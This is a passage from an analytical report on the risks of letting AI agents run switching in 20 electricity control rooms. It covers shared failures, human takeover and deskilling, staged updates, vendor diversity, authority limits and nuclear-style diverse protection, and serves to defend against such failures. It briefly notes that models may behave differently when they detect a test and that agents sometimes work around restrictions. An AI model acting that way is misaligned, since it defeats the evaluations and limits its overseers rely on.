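Even these bounds assume that the fleet stays the same. If the vendor replaces the underlying model twice a year, no version completes a fleet-year. The company can count earlier versions only if it has a reason to think the new one fails in similar ways. Conditions also change, and ten years without a severe regional storm provide little evidence of what the agents would do in one.

Records from other companies' fleets can add evidence, as pooled records from nuclear plants do. Ten companies running similar agents for ten years would provide up to 100 fleet-years of evidence, but effectively fewer if all ten received the same updates on the same night. The pool also has to include years without failures. Newspapers report the stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco but not the months without one, so news stories provide a count of failures but not of fleet-years.

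Simulation is faster. If the company simulated 1,000 varied bad days with all 20 agents running and saw no fleet-wide failure, the same formula would put the upper bound at 0.3 percent per bad day. This holds only if the simulated days resemble real ones, and a simulator can't include a cause that its designers didn't think of. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that no practical experiment can show that life-critical software meets the extremely low failure rates it requires, or that separately written versions fail independently at those rates.

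The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a simulator may not carry over. The company can make the simulator harder to recognise by replaying real data through the usual control software. It can also look for warning signs in service, such as three agents pausing in the same minute, since small shared failures should be more common than large ones.

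A rough estimate may be enough to decide. The company mainly needs to know whether the yearly chance of a fleet-wide failure is above or below the break-even probability, the point at which the replacement stops lowering expected loss. If the plausible range includes that point, more precise arithmetic won't settle the question.

### Attackers choose the time and the target

All these calculations treat failures as accidents. A saboteur can wait for the coldest evening of the year, and can search for the one input that fools every agent, however rarely it would turn up by chance. The number of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones because the fleet itself makes an attack more attractive, by letting one login open 20 control rooms instead of one.

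Sharing a login across rooms can make an attacker much more likely to get into all of them. Suppose there are 20 rooms, and an attempt to break into any one of them succeeds half the time. If the rooms had nothing in common, an attacker would get into all 20 in about one in a million campaigns. If every room used the same login, the attacker would get into all 20 in half of campaigns. The first figure is too low, because an intruder who has broken into one room learns how to enter the next, as reused passwords may have allowed in the Polish attack of 2025.

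Assessors can start from the worst consequence and work backwards, which avoids guessing at attackers' intentions. For this company, the worst case might be that all 20 agents open their main supplies on a freezing evening while the dispatchers are locked out of their screens. The assessors identify the commands that would cause this and the equipment that would carry them out. They then list every account, program and document that could cause an agent to send those commands, and every way an outsider could reach each one. The list might include the vendor's update server, an engineer's laptop and the library of manuals the agents consult.

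Working in this order keeps the assessors from spending most of their time on the most common attacks, such as fraudulent emails, which may have no route to the switches. It also shows where several routes meet. If every route to the worst case passes through the update server, protecting that server matters more than fixing 50 minor weaknesses elsewhere. The method can miss a route that nobody imagines, so the company should also hire testers to look for missed routes, and give them at the start the same access that a vendor's employee would have.

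Testers should report how much harm each route allows and how hard it is to use. They can estimate the chance that an attempt would succeed, but nobody can measure how often a capable attacker will try. The company should therefore calculate the risk for several assumed rates, such as one serious attempt every 5, 20 or 100 years, and see whether the decision changes.

The estimate should also allow for attacks becoming easier. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports research by the security company Frenos, which found that some advanced AI models can plan attacks on industrial systems with high success rates. The research tested planning, not attacks on working plants, and Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, if planning such an attack no longer takes a team of specialists, a rate based on the past ten years is probably too low for the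 next ten.

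## Checking that people can take over again

If a shared fault stops the agents in all 20 control rooms, the harm depends largely on how soon people can take over the switching. Companies often name their staff as the fallback, meaning the people, equipment and procedures that run the service when the automated system can't. But automation can weaken that fallback by taking away the work through which staff learned the job.

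### Harder tasks and less practice

Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out that operators in industrial plants usually take over because something has gone wrong. The task is then harder than everyday control used to be, and they have had less practice at it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only watched for years may have become a novice again. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last command.

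Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their staff had learned under manual control, which the next generation would not have. If 5 percent of the electricity company's dispatchers leave each year, about 40 percent of the staff after ten years will never have done the job without an agent. A successful takeover in the first year is therefore weak evidence that staff could take over in the tenth.

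Even a skilled operator needs time to find out what is happening. According to Bainbridge, people who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor already on duty may not have that feel either. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch attentively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

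People may therefore need the most training when automation is most reliable, because they get the least practice then. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, concluded that faster and more reliable technology had not removed the problem. Neither paper measures how much skill people lose.

### Measurements of doctors and pilots

The best recent measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 examinations. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it only on certain days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction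 and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the season or the mix of patients might still explain part of the fall. Its search found no other direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill.

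In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on days between AI days | After AI was removed |
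|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4 percent | – | 22.4 percent | – |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | – | 27.2 percent |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | – | 36.3 percent |

The inexperienced doctors seemed to improve after the AI was removed, but the gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. With so few doctors, the trial can't rule out a modest loss. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Kudo, Ide and colleagues) also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI between 2021 and 2023, although doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach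 and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better later, but it studied only six doctors.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may wear off once the AI has gone. That would help little in a control room, where a dispatcher would have to take over in the middle of a shift with an agent. The Polish doctors also did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, whereas a dispatcher whose agent did all the switching would get no such practice. But spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from planning a switching job, so dispatchers may not be affected in the same way.

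An older experiment with pilots is closer to that kind of work. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had mostly held up, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental work that the automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. For a dispatcher, the equivalent is knowing which lines are live, so the company should worry more about whether its staff know which command to send than whether they can still send it.

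### How long a takeover takes, and how many people

A takeover succeeds if people can understand the situation and act before harm occurs. Engineers can calculate the time until harm from the state of the network, such as how long a line can carry too much current before it disconnects. They have to measure how long real staff take to understand the situation and how long they take to act.

Suppose the agents in all 20 rooms stop halfway through a job during a storm. In each room's area, the one remaining line will overload and disconnect after 30 minutes, cutting off 20,000 customers. A dispatcher needs two minutes to notice, 15 to work out which switches have moved and where the repair crews are, and eight to finish the job. That makes 25 minutes, so a dispatcher in every room could prevent all the outages with five minutes to spare. If working out the situation took 30 minutes, the upper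 end of Bainbridge's range, every dispatcher would be too late.

The company currently plans to keep a supervising dispatcher in each of its 20 rooms. After a few good years, it might let one supervisor cover five rooms, leaving four supervisors on duty. Each would finish the job in the first room after 25 minutes, the second after 48 and the fifth after 117. The job would be done in time in only four rooms, and the 320,000 customers served by the other 16 would lose power. Waymo's remote staff faced the same kind of queue when San Francisco's traffic lights went out.

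To save all 20 rooms, the company would need 16 more trained people at their desks within seven minutes, which rules out calling them in from home. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, so 20 desks would need about 100 dispatchers and four desks about 20. The company can't count cutting those 80 posts as a saving and also claim the protection of the fallback, because the fallback needs the same 80 posts.

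Most days are easier than this one. The region has only five or six critical jobs a day, so four supervisors could usually take over all the jobs in progress. The company could guarantee this for planned work by never letting the agents have more jobs in progress than there are supervisors on duty. It can't control how many lines fail in a storm, but forecasts usually give it a day to prepare, which it wouldn't have before an attack. Staffing 20 rooms through a storm in two 12-hour shifts takes 40 people, so the company would need 20 besides its supervisors, perhaps planners who had kept up their switching skills.

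### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of dispatchers' computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The attacks began within 30 minutes of one another, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, based on interviews with the companies' staff. The attackers also tried to delay the recovery by wiping computers, disabling devices that connected the control rooms to substations, and scheduling backup power supplies to switch off.

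The dispatchers could see what was happening but couldn't stop it. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) reports that staff at one company disabled an administrator's account, but the attackers continued with a second one. Another company cut off remote access in time to save a single substation. Dispatchers eventually shut down the control software and sent technicians to the substations, more than 50 of which they could no longer control remotely.

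The technicians closed the breakers by hand, and all customers had power again within three to six hours, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an analysis by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (Behr and Sobczak, 2016) explains that they could do this because the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. These controls didn't depend on the software that the attackers had taken over. SANS warned that companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large areas this way.

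Although the outage was short, the three companies were still operating under constraints two months later, according to CISA. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the attack's effect on the power system as low by national standards, and recommends that companies rehearse cutting off remote access quickly.

The company with 20 control rooms should check that crews can operate every remotely controlled switch on site, and count the crews. If 200 substations each needed a 45-minute visit, including travel, 40 crews would need almost four hours.

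### A backup that stopped on the same flight plan

Britain's air traffic service, NATS, had both a backup computer and a manual fallback when its flight planning system failed on 28 August 2023. The failure still affected more than 700,000 passengers and others. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces it to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

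The software had to work out where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. The airline's plan included a point called DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. A European system then added more points to the route, including another DVL, for Deauville in France. The software treated the two as the same place and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It then stopped, as designed, to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

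The two computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software. NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was mainly meant for hardware failures, and it was a sensible design for those. The software had already processed more than 15 million flight plans without this happening. NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate names, but the manufacturer missed part of that requirement when writing the code.

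Staff then entered flight data by hand. They had seven terminals and could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. The controllers' system held data for the next four hours, but NATS estimates that after about two hours staff can no longer keep up with flight changes by hand. NATS therefore limited departures, to as few as 30 an hour at the worst point, although some flights were exempt and others were outside the scheme. The panel learned of no safety incidents caused by the failure.

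Restarting the software didn't help, because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue and stopped it each time. An engineer on call at home took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. NATS took more than four hours to ask the manufacturer for help, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

The Ukrainian technicians succeeded partly because they had only a limited number of breakers to close. At NATS, staff would have had to enter hundreds of plans every hour until the computers worked again. NATS calculated that it would need about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year, to provide 80 percent of the computers' capacity by hand during the busiest seven months. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. Even if the extra staff had prevented all of that cost, hiring them would have been worth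 the money only if such failures happened at least once every seven to nine years. The panel agreed that replacing the computers with people on this scale wasn't justified, but thought the software should have been able to set the faulty plan aside and carry on.

An electricity company can check its backup for this weakness with little extra work. Whenever an input stops or misleads the agent in testing, engineers should give the same input to the backup. If the backup also fails, it protects against broken hardware but not against that fault.

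### Drills without warning

The times in the 20-room example are guesses, and a drill can replace them with measurements. The company should start in the simulator, stopping the agents in all 20 rooms in the same minute with only the normal number of supervisors on duty. It can then run drills on the real network, one room at a time. In each drill, a manager stops the agent partway through a routine job that can safely be paused, while a second dispatcher who knows about the drill stands by to protect the crews.

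Staff who know the date of a drill will read up beforehand, so the company should choose dates at random and include nights and holidays. The British failure came on a public holiday, which is why the engineer was at home. Observers should record when the dispatcher notices the problem, when they can correctly say which lines are live, and when they finish. They should also look for the practical obstacles that delayed NATS, such as a login that staff couldn't readily verify, poor documentation of how systems connect, and no single person in charge. CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is actively working against them, so in some simulator drills the screens should show false information.

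The slowest results matter more than the average. If the harm comes after 30 minutes, and half the dispatchers need 20 minutes to take over while the other half need 35, the average is under 30 but half the takeovers fail. A small number of drills can also mislead, since 20 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of about 14 percent, by the method used earlier for fleet-years. The company should report results separately for dispatchers hired after the agents arrived, because they will eventually be the whole staff.

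If the results are poor, dispatchers need more practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. If the company's staff did one job in ten by hand, they would do 200 a year, or ten for each of 20 supervisors. Before the change, each of the 100 dispatchers did about 20. At one serious error in 1,000 jobs, the manual jobs would lead to about 8,000 lost customer-hours a year, a tenth of the region's original loss. The added loss would be smaller, because the agents would have made some errors in those jobs too.

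Routine jobs don't prepare dispatchers for a storm, so they would still need the simulator. The simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies for those. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

### When people are too slow or too expensive

For some functions, no amount of practice would let people take over in time. Nobody could have diagnosed the voltage problem in the 22 seconds it took the Iberian grid to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Bainbridge accepted that failures within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) would similarly let AI in infrastructure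 act alone where people are physically too slow, provided that its design and safeguards keep it safe, but would require a person to approve high-consequence steps such as restoring service.

The fallback for a very fast function can be a simpler machine. If an AI agent controls voltage across a region, for example, each substation can have a simple controller that connects a reactor at a set voltage. The controller would do the job less well than a good agent, but it would need none of the agent's software, data or network connections. Engineers would have to test it both with the agent switched off and with the agent sending wrong commands.

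Another fallback is a reduced service that people can sustain. NATS did this by limiting flights. The electricity company could cancel planned switching and keep every healthy line in service until the agents were working again. That would delay repairs and work only if the network had enough spare capacity when the agents stopped. People can therefore still help protect fast functions by keeping larger reserves in the hours before a failure and restoring supply after one.

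Claims that a manual fallback costs too much deserve more scrutiny than claims that people are too slow. Physics determines how fast a voltage collapse spreads, but whether a fallback costs too much depends on the harm it prevents, and most of that harm may fall on others outside the company. In the British case, NATS would have paid for the extra staff, while airlines lost about £65 million. If a company chooses to have neither a manual nor an automatic fallback for a function, its loss estimate should assume that an outage lasts until engineers have repaired the agent.

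## Keeping one fault from reaching every site

A fallback shortens a failure that has already reached every control room. Engineers can also make such failures rarer or smaller by updating a few rooms at a time, running different software in different rooms, limiting what an agent may do, and installing protection that works without the agent.

The main official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and covers some of these measures much more fully than others.

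### Updating a few rooms at a time

In a staged update, engineers install a new version at a few sites, wait, and continue only if nothing goes wrong. If the electricity company updates one of its 20 rooms and a defect appears before it updates the others, the defect affects 100,000 customers instead of two million.

How long to wait depends on how quickly a defect would show. If it crashes the agent immediately, an hour is enough. If it causes a wrong command in one switching job in 50, engineers need about 150 jobs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once, by the method used earlier for fleet-years. Each room does only 100 critical jobs a year.

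| Rooms updated first | Customers exposed | Time to complete 150 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 18 months |
| 5 | 500,000 | 16 weeks |
| 20 | 2 million | 4 weeks |

Updating a small group of sites first limits the damage but reveals rare defects slowly, and an 18-month wait is impossible if the vendor replaces the model twice a year. Engineers should therefore run the new version on recorded jobs before the staged update begins. Five years of records contain 10,000 jobs, and this defect would appear about 200 times if the simulator reproduced it. The staged update then only has to reveal defects that the simulator missed.

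On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, crashing about 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when a new version of its software defined a template with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values. The first four detection rules that used the template, released by late April, caused no trouble because they accepted anything in the last field, so the software never looked for the missing value. One of two new rules in July required a particular value in that field, and computers crashed when the software tried to read a value that didn't exist.

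The tests missed the defect because all 12 test cases accepted anything in that field. A program that checked new rules was written on the assumption that the software would supply all 21 values.

The Stack, a technology news site, explains that CrowdStrike released new versions of its software to early adopters first, but didn't do the same with detection rules. The early release in February couldn't reveal the defect because nothing triggered it then, and the July rule that triggered it wasn't released in stages. Computers crashed almost as soon as they started using the rule, so releasing it to a small group first and waiting a short time would probably have been enough to catch the defect. CrowdStrike has since introduced both steps, and customers can now choose when and where they receive new rules.

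The electricity company should therefore roll out in stages any update that can change an agent's behaviour, including updates to its instructions, network map and library of manuals. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor could change it for all 20 rooms without installing anything, so the contract should let the company keep a fixed version.

Releasing updates in stages doesn't protect against a defect that appears only when the same condition triggers it at every site, such as the date error that may have stopped Poland's trains. An attacker who controls the update server could also write malicious code that stays inactive until every control room has it. Engineers have to look for these faults by simulating storms and setting test clocks forward.

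The main drawback is delay. CrowdStrike distributed its rules quickly because they help detect new kinds of attack. If the electricity company took three months to install a security fix everywhere, attackers could study the fix, find the weakness it corrects, and attack the rooms that didn't have it yet. For urgent fixes, the company could wait hours between groups instead of weeks.

To test the process, engineers can hide a harmless fault, such as a wrong status message, in a trial update and see how many rooms it reaches before someone stops it. The first group should include a room with an unusual network, since a room with an ordinary one may reveal little.

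CISA and its partners recommend testing AI on purpose-built equipment and then on realistic systems with real hardware before it goes into service. They don't ask companies to stagger updates across sites, so a company could follow the guidance and still update all 20 rooms on the same night.

### Different agents in different rooms

Suppose the company buys agents from two vendors and uses each vendor's agent in ten of its 20 rooms. Each agent has a 2 percent chance per year of a fault that stops it everywhere. With a single vendor, the company would have a 2 percent chance each year of losing all 20 rooms. With two, if the faults are independent, the chance of losing at least ten rises to about 4 percent, but the chance of losing all 20 in the same year falls to 0.04 percent.

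The average number of rooms lost is 0.4 a year with one vendor or two. Using two is therefore worthwhile only if losing 20 rooms is more than twice as bad as losing ten, which is likely if neighbouring rooms depend on each other for help. If 30 percent of each vendor's faults also affected the other, the chance of losing every room would be about 0.6 percent, less than a third of the single-vendor figure.

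Like Knight and Leveson's students, different vendors' agents may make the same mistakes, so a second vendor protects less against errors of judgement than against one company's bad update or stolen password. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If three forecasts have equally large errors and each pair has correlation *r*, averaging them changes the variance of the error as follows:

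Var(average) = Var(single) × (1 + 2*r*) / 3

If the errors were independent, the variance would fall by two-thirds. It falls by about half at a correlation of 0.2, and by only 15 percent at 0.77. How much the errors overlap also depends on the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of only about 0.38 to 0.65 between their failures.

A model's developer is a poor guide to whether its errors will differ from another model's. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found, contrary to expectation, that a checker from another model family did not share fewer errors. A Gemma model from Google and the larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba made more similar errors than the two Qwen models did. The most useful pairs combined a model that tended not to commit to a verdict with one that readily did, although this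 observation rests on only six arrangements.

A more systematic way to choose models is to compare what they write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* did this for 38 models by compressing their answers in pairs, since texts with similar patterns compress better together. On a scale where 0 means no more shared wrong answers than chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar models averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might roughly halve the shared errors beyond chance, but wouldn't eliminate them.

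The company should base its final choice on tests in its own simulator. Suppose its current agent fails in ten of 1,000 jobs. One candidate for the other ten rooms fails in 12 jobs, including six that the current agent also fails. Another fails in 15, but only two of those are jobs the current agent fails. The second candidate is less accurate but does more to prevent a region-wide failure. Engineers should repeat the comparison after updates, because two vendors may switch to the same underlying model.

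Variety also takes a lot of work to maintain. Each agent needs its own tests and drills, and dispatchers who move between rooms have to know both agents. Each agent also does only half the jobs, so rare defects take longer to appear. An attacker has two update servers and two sets of maintenance accounts to try. Breaking into either agent's server or accounts could open ten rooms, although reaching all 20 would usually require breaching both agents.

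CISA and its partners recommend that companies require vendors to list their software components and disclose where they host their models, which could reveal that two products depend on the same model. They also suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as separate voltage readings. They don't ask companies to use different models.

### Limits on an agent's authority

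The company can restrict an agent to a short list of commands, limit how many customers it may disconnect in a given period, and require a dispatcher's approval for irreversible steps. Agents sometimes work around restrictions, so separate equipment between the agent and the switches should enforce these limits.

A rate limit gives people time to react, as a trading halt does, but it contains a shared fault better when it covers the whole region than when it covers each agent separately. Suppose a bad update makes all 20 agents start disconnecting customers, and staff need 25 minutes to cut the agents off. If each agent may disconnect 20,000 customers in any ten minutes, it can disconnect 20,000 at the start, 20,000 more after ten minutes and another 20,000 after 20 minutes. That makes 60,000 customers per agent, or 1.2 million across the region. If the same limit applies to the region as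 a whole, the total is 60,000.

However, in a severe power shortage the grid may have to cut off hundreds of thousands of customers within seconds, so automatic load shedding and dispatchers' own commands must bypass the regional limit. All the rooms also share the equipment that enforces this limit. If it failed and blocked every command from the agents, dispatchers would need another way to reach the switches.

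Rate limits can't prevent a single command from killing someone, such as a command to re-energise a line while a crew is working on it. That step should need a dispatcher's approval. If a typical job has ten steps, dispatchers across the region would get about 55 requests a day if they had to approve every step. If they approved only the two most dangerous, they would get about 11, which would leave them time to phone the crew instead of trusting the agent's record of the crew's location. Approval slows the work, and neither approval nor a rate limit helps when an agent fails to act.

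Engineers can test the limits by logging in to a test system with an agent's credentials and trying forbidden commands, and by sending commands from all 20 rooms at once. They should also plant unsafe requests in the simulator and count how many the dispatchers approve. If dispatchers approve half of them, the approval step stops only about half of the agent's dangerous commands.

The joint guidance is most specific about this measure. CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's control of equipment unless a person is involved, defining safe operating bounds, and adding points where people can intervene. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. On a strict reading, this would rule out letting a language-model agent decide alone that a power line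 is safe to re-energise.

Some uses of AI need tighter limits than others. In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) sort possible uses at grid companies into four levels by how serious the consequences could be. An agent that drafts a maintenance schedule could have much more freedom than one that operates switches.

### A backup that caused the failure

Adding a second agent that can take over from the first does not always make a system safer. One example is an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. The outage began shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, and AWS had restored most services by the following afternoon.

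AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner regularly wrote new lists of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these lists. AWS ran the copies in separate groups of data centres so that one could fail without stopping the updates.

That night, one Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, a second Enactor installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The first Enactor then overwrote the new list with its old one. The second deleted that old list as outdated, although it was now in use. This removed DynamoDB's main regional address from the directory, and none of the three Enactors could restore it.

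Engineers restored the directory by hand in a little over two and a half hours, but some other services took almost 12 more hours to recover. AWS finished restoring Redshift, another database, early on 21 October. One system had so many servers to reconnect that its attempts expired before it could finish them, and AWS had no established procedure for this. In another system, automatic health checks removed working equipment from service until engineers turned that function off. Although the fault was in Northern Virginia, a hidden dependency also stopped some Redshift users in every AWS region from running queries.

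Running the Enactors in separate places protected AWS against losing a data centre, but all three could still change the same record. Two switching agents could interfere in a similar way. If a standby took over from an agent that seemed frozen, and that agent then resumed its old plan, it might open a line that the standby had just made a town's only supply. The company should let only one agent control a room at a time, and have the equipment check that the plan is still current before carrying out each command. Engineers can test this by delaying one agent for several minutes partway through a job.

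AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also promised to limit how much equipment an automatic health check can remove, which is the same kind of protection as the regional limit on disconnections.

### Protection that works without the AI

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has worked for decades on how to protect a plant when every copy of a digital system fails. A protection system shuts the reactor down when readings become dangerous, but a software defect shared by the system's redundant channels could disable them all at the same time.

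*Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) describes the policy the NRC adopted in 1993. An applicant had to assume that a common-cause failure had disabled the digital system and then work through each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of protection, meaning one unlikely to fail from the same cause. The control room also needed independent displays and manual controls for critical functions such as stopping the nuclear reaction and cooling the core.

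The NRC revised the policy in May 2023. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out four requirements, each with a rough equivalent for the switching agents.

| What a nuclear applicant must do | Equivalent for the 20 rooms |
|---|---|
| Assess the whole plant's layers of protection, in detail that matches the risk | Assess the region's network as well as the agent |
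| Analyse each possible common-cause failure with realistic assumptions, a risk assessment or both | Assume that all the agents stop, or send the same wrong command, during a storm |
| Show that the failure is preventable, manageable or adds little risk, or else provide a diverse means | Show what would protect crews and customers without the agents |
| Provide independent displays and manual controls, or an equally safe alternative | Give dispatchers screens and switches that don't use the agents' software |

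The old policy required a diverse means, a backup unlikely to fail for the same reason, whenever a common-cause failure could disable a safety function. Applicants can now rely on other measures if they show that those measures are adequate or that the failure adds little risk. Dorman's proposal had kept the requirement for independent controls, because without them nobody could operate critical functions by hand after a digital failure, but the final policy lets applicants propose an alternative to those controls.

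The NRC made this change even though, according to Dorman, there is too little experience to estimate the probability of such failures with confidence. Staff therefore accept calculations that assume a deliberately high probability and show how much the plant's risk would rise. For the most important systems, they don't accept calculations showing that good design has made the failure less likely. The lack of data was still a problem in 2026. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, suggest adding failures of digital equipment to the NRC's main data collection system.

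The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guide for staff who review applications, says that engineers can fully test only fairly simple digital systems, because more complex ones can fail in too many ways. Learned models are even harder to test fully. The electricity company should therefore assume that a fleet-wide failure is likely, even if a vendor says that good training has made one unlikely.

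Reviewers also consider failures that make equipment act when it shouldn't, so the company should plan for agents that open switches unprompted as well as agents that stop working. When systems are connected, reviewers hold them all to the standard for the most important one, so a scheduling assistant that can send orders to the switching agents should meet the same standard as those agents.

The policy is still changing. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes a regulation that would require designers of safety systems to address common-cause failure but leave the methods flexible. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, a much broader proposal in July 2026 would let applicants justify departures from the NRC's general design criteria without requesting a separate exemption.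 One of those criteria calls for diversity in protection systems where practical, so applicants might find it easier to justify less diversity.

For the electricity company, separate protection could include a padlock that a crew puts on a switch, a local device that prevents an earthed line from being energised, and relays that disconnect overloaded lines. These would work even if every agent sent the wrong command. But they prevent only certain accidents and can't plan a job or restore supply. Protective devices acting together can also make things worse, as they did in the Iberian blackout. And shutting down a grid, unlike shutting down a reactor, doesn't make customers safe.

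The equipment would be expensive to install and maintain at hundreds of substations, so the company should start where a wrong command could kill someone or black out a large area. Engineers can test it by isolating a substation from the network and having the agent send the most harmful commands they can think of, with false readings on its screens. They should also trace the power supply, sensors and settings of each protective device to make sure it shares none of them with the agent.

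CISA and its partners recommend much of this, including a way to return every AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, thresholds for doing so, and plans for bypassing or replacing a failed AI. The NRC expects a documented explanation of why a diverse means is unlikely to fail from the same cause, but CISA and its partners don't ask for one. The company should write one for each safeguard and review it whenever the vendor changes the agent.

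## Adding up the risks and deciding

Drills, limits and separate protection all cost money, so the electricity company has to work out how much each is worth, and whether to install the agents at all. The 20-room example now includes enough figures to answer both questions. The figures are hypothetical, so the answers don't apply to any real grid, but a company can follow the same steps with its own figures.

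### How rare a fleet-wide failure has to be

Dispatchers' switching errors now cause 80,000 customer-hours of outages a year. Suppose the agents make 80 percent fewer errors that affect one room at a time, and each error does as much harm as before. The yearly loss then falls to 16,000 customer-hours. The saving of 64,000 customer-hours is just under two minutes per customer per year.

Suppose also that a fleet-wide failure would cut off all two million customers for 24 hours, a loss of 48 million customer-hours. The *break-even probability* is the yearly chance of such a failure at which the replacement stops lowering expected loss. If *L₀* is the yearly loss now, *L₁* the yearly loss from the agents' separate errors, and *C* the loss from one fleet-wide failure, then:

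break-even probability = (*L₀* − *L₁*) / *C* = 64,000 / 48,000,000 ≈ 0.0013

That is about once in 750 years. If the agents all fail together more often than that, customers lose more hours of power on average than they do now. Only failures that the agents add count towards the limit.

This limit is demanding when expressed as a beta factor, the share of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause. With 80 percent fewer errors, each room has a serious error about once in 50 years, or 0.02 a year. If about 7 percent of those errors came from a cause that affected every room and blacked out the region, they would cancel the benefit. The IEC 61508 checklist allows a beta factor of up to 10 percent even for hardware. The comparison is rough because many shared errors would do less harm than a day-long blackout, but it gives no reason to be confident that the limit would be met.

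The company can't settle the matter from experience either. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 2,250 fleet-years without a fleet-wide failure to show that the true rate was below break-even.

### Changing the design

The company can instead make a fleet-wide failure less harmful. Suppose it keeps enough trained dispatchers and crews to restore supply in four hours, and installs updates in five rooms first and catches faults before they reach the others.

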